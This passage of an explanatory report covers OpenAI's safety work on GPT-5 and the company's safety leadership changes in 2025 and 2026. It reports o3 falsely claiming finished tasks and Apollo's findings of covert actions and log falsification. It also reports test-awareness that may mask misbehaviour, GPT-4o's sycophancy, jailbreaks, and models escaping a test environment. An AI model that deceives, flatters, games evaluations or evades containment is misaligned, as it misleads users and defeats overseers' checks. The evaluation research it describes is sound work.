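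### Limits of the evidence

The matched pair is the best evidence for the method, and it supports the claim about helpfulness more strongly than the claim about safety. People rated only three percentage points more answers as safe, but the gain in helpfulness was large. The larger safety gains from o3 to gpt-5-thinking could have other causes, since those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

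OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models to follow it, and then graded them against it. A model could therefore score well by learning OpenAI's idea of safety, even where that idea is wrong. The human ratings are a partial check on this, because the reviewers used their own judgment, but the ratings covered only illicit behavior.

The average helpfulness scores for two models can cover different prompts because the researchers scored only safe answers. If one model answers a difficult prompt unsafely, that answer drops out of its average, while the other model's cautious answer to the same prompt still counts. The human comparisons avoid this problem because reviewers compared both answers whether or not they were safe. Yuan and colleagues also don't specify whether the refusal-trained model in the matched pair learned the old or the new policy on illicit behavior. If it learned the old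 one, some of the gain in helpfulness came from the new policy rather than the training method.

The safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the matched refusal-trained model in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behavior. The researchers thought the extra failures were probably less severe. The extra failures would fit the design of the reward, since a model that tries to say something useful has more chances to say too much than one that refuses.

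The four categories in the main test did not include self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. The method is also hard to apply to these subjects, because a general answer that is harmless to most people may harm someone in distress.

### Outside tests

Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI hired 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security to try to get its models to help plan violent attacks. They compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 without knowing which was which, and judged gpt-5-thinking's answer safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributed the result to safe completions and to differences in how much detail the models gave.

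Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, ran its own tests with more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations. Its team found gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on dangerous capabilities and prohibited content, but also found that the model could do better at recognizing and responding to some situations where a user seemed to be in mental or emotional distress.

The harshest outside assessment concerned that same area. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, published a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). In one case GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional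 suicide note addressed to the user's parents, which GPT-4o refused to do. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that, according to CCDH, GPT-5 often put warnings right beside the harmful material.

CCDH blamed the new method, claiming that safe completions were worse than refusals at preventing unsafe answers, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). CCDH's results don't establish this. With 120 prompts, a difference of 11 harmful answers could be due to chance (p is about 0.15 in a simple test that treats the two sets of answers as independent). GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in many ways besides their safety training. And CCDH counted as harmful some answers that OpenAI's approach might deliberately allow, such as fiction or general information with warnings.

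GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, according to slides by Kaun (2026) of CCDH. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Safe-completion training may have contributed, since it rewards a model for offering alternatives when it can't fully help. But GPT-5 may have tended to end answers of all kinds with an offer, and CCDH's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

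OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, which lacks some of the protections in ChatGPT. It also said the results didn't reflect changes made in early October, including an updated model that better recognized distress, the routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the model update to 3 October.

The first part of the reply is only partly convincing, because CCDH had also found problems in ChatGPT itself. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test on 16 September in which its researchers used a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They sometimes added that a request was "for a presentation". ChatGPT described its answers as careful or educational, but still wrote a fictional goodbye note and a five-day diet plan of about 500 calories a day.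 CCDH selected the 20 worst answers to report to OpenAI, so the test shows that such failures happened but not how common they were. It also took place before the October changes.

A later test suggests that these changes did not solve the problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes the test to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", apparently the same group. The researchers judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. They tested the whole product in late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about safe completions in particular.

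OpenAI seems to have intended safe completions for more than GPT-5. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as the next step after rule-based rewards, which OpenAI had developed for GPT-4 and Heidecke had worked on. OpenAI used safe completions for both the fast and the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and planned to continue this line of research. Later models therefore probably kept some form of the method, though not necessarily the same reward.

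### Harder tests for prohibited content

By the time GPT-5 came out, recent models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test for prohibited content, so the test could no longer show whether a new model was safer. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results and use "production benchmarks" instead, a harder set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. The conversations cover several languages and usually involve many exchanges, so they can reveal when a model refuses a request at first but gives in later.

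On the new benchmarks, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. The fast model, gpt-5-main, had more mixed results against GPT-4o. It did significantly better on violent and nonviolent illicit behavior, which OpenAI credited to safe completions, but significantly worse on sexually exploitative content and on threatening hate speech, where GPT-4.5 had also trailed GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual answers and judged the violations low in severity. The company promised improvements in both areas. Gpt-5-main was also worse than GPT-4o at following higher-priority instructions when a user tried to override them, and OpenAI said it would fix this too.

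The jailbreak results look better than they should because OpenAI had changed the measure since GPT-4.5. Gpt-5-thinking scored at least 0.995 on every category of StrongReject, but the new scores apparently cover all the jailbreak techniques tested, not only the most effective tenth. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.37 to between 0.937 and 0.981, depending on the category, under the new measure. The GPT-5 scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the most effective jailbreaks.

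### Deception and awareness of testing

OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 more honest about its work. The company defines deception as an answer that misrepresents what the model reasoned or did. For example, o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, because a model that fools an imperfect grader still gets the reward.

To counter it, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have. In others, its web browser returned errors, or a user asked about an image that wasn't there. The deception rates in three tests fell sharply:

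| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Questions about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |

These tests closely resemble the situations OpenAI used in training, so they may exaggerate how much more honest the model became in general. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an academic test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. There, gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3.

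OpenAI also examined a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In OpenAI's own check, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. Some of the deception was minor, such as leaving out a required citation.

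Apollo Research, the outside group that had tested GPT-4.5 for scheming, ran 26 evaluations designed to tempt gpt-5-thinking into covert or deceptive actions. The model took such actions in about 4% of attempts, compared with 8% for o3. The rate was 28% for the helpful-only version. In a test in which the model was under pressure to falsify a log, it did so 3.4% of the time when it had a mild goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when Apollo told it that the goal was its only measure of success.

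Apollo also found that gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about whether it was in a test and what the grader wanted. It showed this awareness less often when it acted covertly, which suggests it may behave better when it suspects a test. If so, the 4% rate could make the model look more honest than it is. This is only a correlation, though, and the model often acted covertly even after considering that it might be in a test. METR, which spent three weeks evaluating the model, saw similar behavior. In one run gpt-5-thinking correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed wrong.

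This problem should affect the figures from ordinary conversations less, because those conversations look less like tests. But in everyday use, a model rarely faces the kind of pressure that Apollo applied.

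## Sycophancy, users in distress and the change of leadership (April 2025 to July 2026)

On 24 April 2025, eight days after it released o3, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. It also reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

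### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each, staff tested many small training changes separately and combined them into a single model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each answer on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The weight on each signal shaped how the finished model behaved.

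The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on users' ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60.

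The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

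Those signals were a poor check on sycophancy. People who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a flattering model, so the user trial had a similar bias to the new training signal. The safety tests that could block a launch didn't cover sycophancy either. They mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm and how it answered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mainly to track progress.

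The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. It also planned to add a sycophancy test to its launch process, let some volunteers try models earlier and announce even small updates. The company's account doesn't name anyone responsible, so Heidecke's part in the decision to launch is unclear.

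### Sycophancy in GPT-5

Changing a system prompt is quick but affects a model's behavior less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test prompts, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users.

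The trials are better evidence than the fixed test because they used ordinary conversations. But both relied on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy. The company also reported only the relative fall in the trials, so it is unknown how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

A model that doesn't flatter people can still handle a crisis badly. Microsoft's testers had noted that gpt-5-thinking could improve its responses to some users in distress. In August, OpenAI said it was still working on emotional dependency and distress, which it found hard to measure partly because they seemed to be rare. It said it was asking clinicians to comment on its definitions and tests.

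### Lawsuits and the autumn 2025 changes

Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. That month seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. The release was in 2024, before Heidecke led Safety Systems. OpenAI replied that it trained ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

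On 2 September, a week after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. The company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It released the updated default model on 3 October.

OpenAI published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had written ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad responses look like, trained the model on them and measured how often it fell short. It estimated that the new model fell short 65% to 80% less often than the August version.

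| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard responses in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
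| Automated score on difficult conversations, August to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The user figure for suicide counts only people whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible planning or intent. SiliconANGLE put the number of users in severe distress at more than a million a week, which is consistent with ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

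The estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare. If 70 people in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will add about 100 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its figures might change substantially.

The evidence that the model improved is fairly strong, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The largest gains came on the automated tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was likely to score poorly. On two older self-harm tests, the share of unsafe answers fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% on conversations about intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% on requests for instructions.

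As a more independent check, the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no clinicians' figures comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5, so the 65% to 80% figure rests on its own measurements. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with about half for two people answering at random. None of the measures show whether users were better off afterwards.

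OpenAI also tried to keep its models' safeguards from weakening during long conversations. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. It later tested "safety summaries", which were intended to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that the summaries made no meaningful difference to which answers users preferred in everyday chats.

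Critics were not satisfied, and CCDH was still reporting harmful answers in late 2026. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had earlier pushed to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like, and was now telling users that it could not replace real relationships. The criticism has some merit, since a warmer personality may well encourage the attachment that OpenAI was trying to reduce. OpenAI made one lasting change to its procedures by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

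### Andrea Vallone and the model policy team

The model policy team was responsible for much of this work. It led core parts of OpenAI's safety research, including how ChatGPT should respond to users in crisis. Its head, Andrea Vallone, told colleagues in October that she was leaving at the end of the year, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. OpenAI said her team would report directly to Heidecke while the company looked for a replacement.

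Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI and built up the team, which also worked on the release of GPT-4 and the reasoning models. She said she spent her last year there researching "a question with almost no established precedents". Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that she joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in January 2026.

### The cybersecurity warning and a new head of Preparedness

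In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High capability in cybersecurity, having given a similar warning about biology in June. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of hacking puzzles in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, solved 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could be High.

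Puzzle scores are only indirect evidence of what a model could do against a real company. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was that models could now work on their own long enough to make brute-force attacks possible. He added that any defended system would catch such attacks "pretty easily". OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of outside security experts to advise its teams, and was privately testing Aardvark, a tool that finds security holes in software so that developers can fix them.

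OpenAI issued the warning when the Preparedness team had no head. Two executives had shared the job after Mądry's move in 2024, but one left within months and the other changed teams in July 2025, according to Mashable's *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness*. The second was apparently Candela, who had already written in April that he was working on healthcare. By the end of the year, the post had been empty for five or eight months, depending on which date is right. Either way, nobody seems to have held it when OpenAI released GPT-5.

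Altman advertised the job on X on 27 December, mentioning mental health and cybersecurity. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned it would be "a stressful job" and that the salary was $555,000 plus equity. The new head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework and put it into practice. In February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. By then OpenAI had rated a new coding model High for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

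OpenAI's listing for the job, *Head of Preparedness*, placed it in the Safety Systems department, so Scandinaro probably reported to Heidecke. OpenAI does not seem to have named Scandinaro's manager publicly.

### The July 2026 reorganization

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Weng had held the same title in 2024, although The Next Web described the role as newly created. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent successor.

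Chen's reasons for the change were mainly practical. In the memo, which WIRED obtained, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can correct problems during training, whereas a team that first sees the finished model may only be able to delay it or add filters.

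The Next Web reported that critics replied that a safety team inside a research organization has less power to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a Substack commentary, argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. Safety staff now answered to Glaese, and Glaese to Chen, whose researchers build the models that the safety staff assess. Chen is responsible for both launch dates and safety concerns when they conflict.

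The sycophancy episode gives some support to each side. Earlier involvement might have shown OpenAI that the thumbs-up signal was distorting the training. But some testers did raise doubts before launch and the company overruled them, which critics expect to happen more often. Safety Systems had never had a veto, so the reorganization did not remove one. It could still weaken the team's influence, but it is hard to judge how much without knowing whom Heidecke had reported to.

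### After Heidecke

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied the report. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

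The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the separate risks, and OpenAI did not dispute that. After about six months as head of Preparedness, Scandinaro left the role to study the implications of self-improving AI. Engadget understood his leaving the role to be the only change (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The work therefore continued, but without a leader responsible only for Preparedness.

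Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent successor to Heidecke by early December 2026. In its August statement, the company called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim", so she may have taken the job permanently.

The board's Safety and Security Committee remained outside this chain of command. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. On other occasions the committee had asked for more information before the final review.

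By November 2026 OpenAI had added checks at earlier stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, it said that a model now had to pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.
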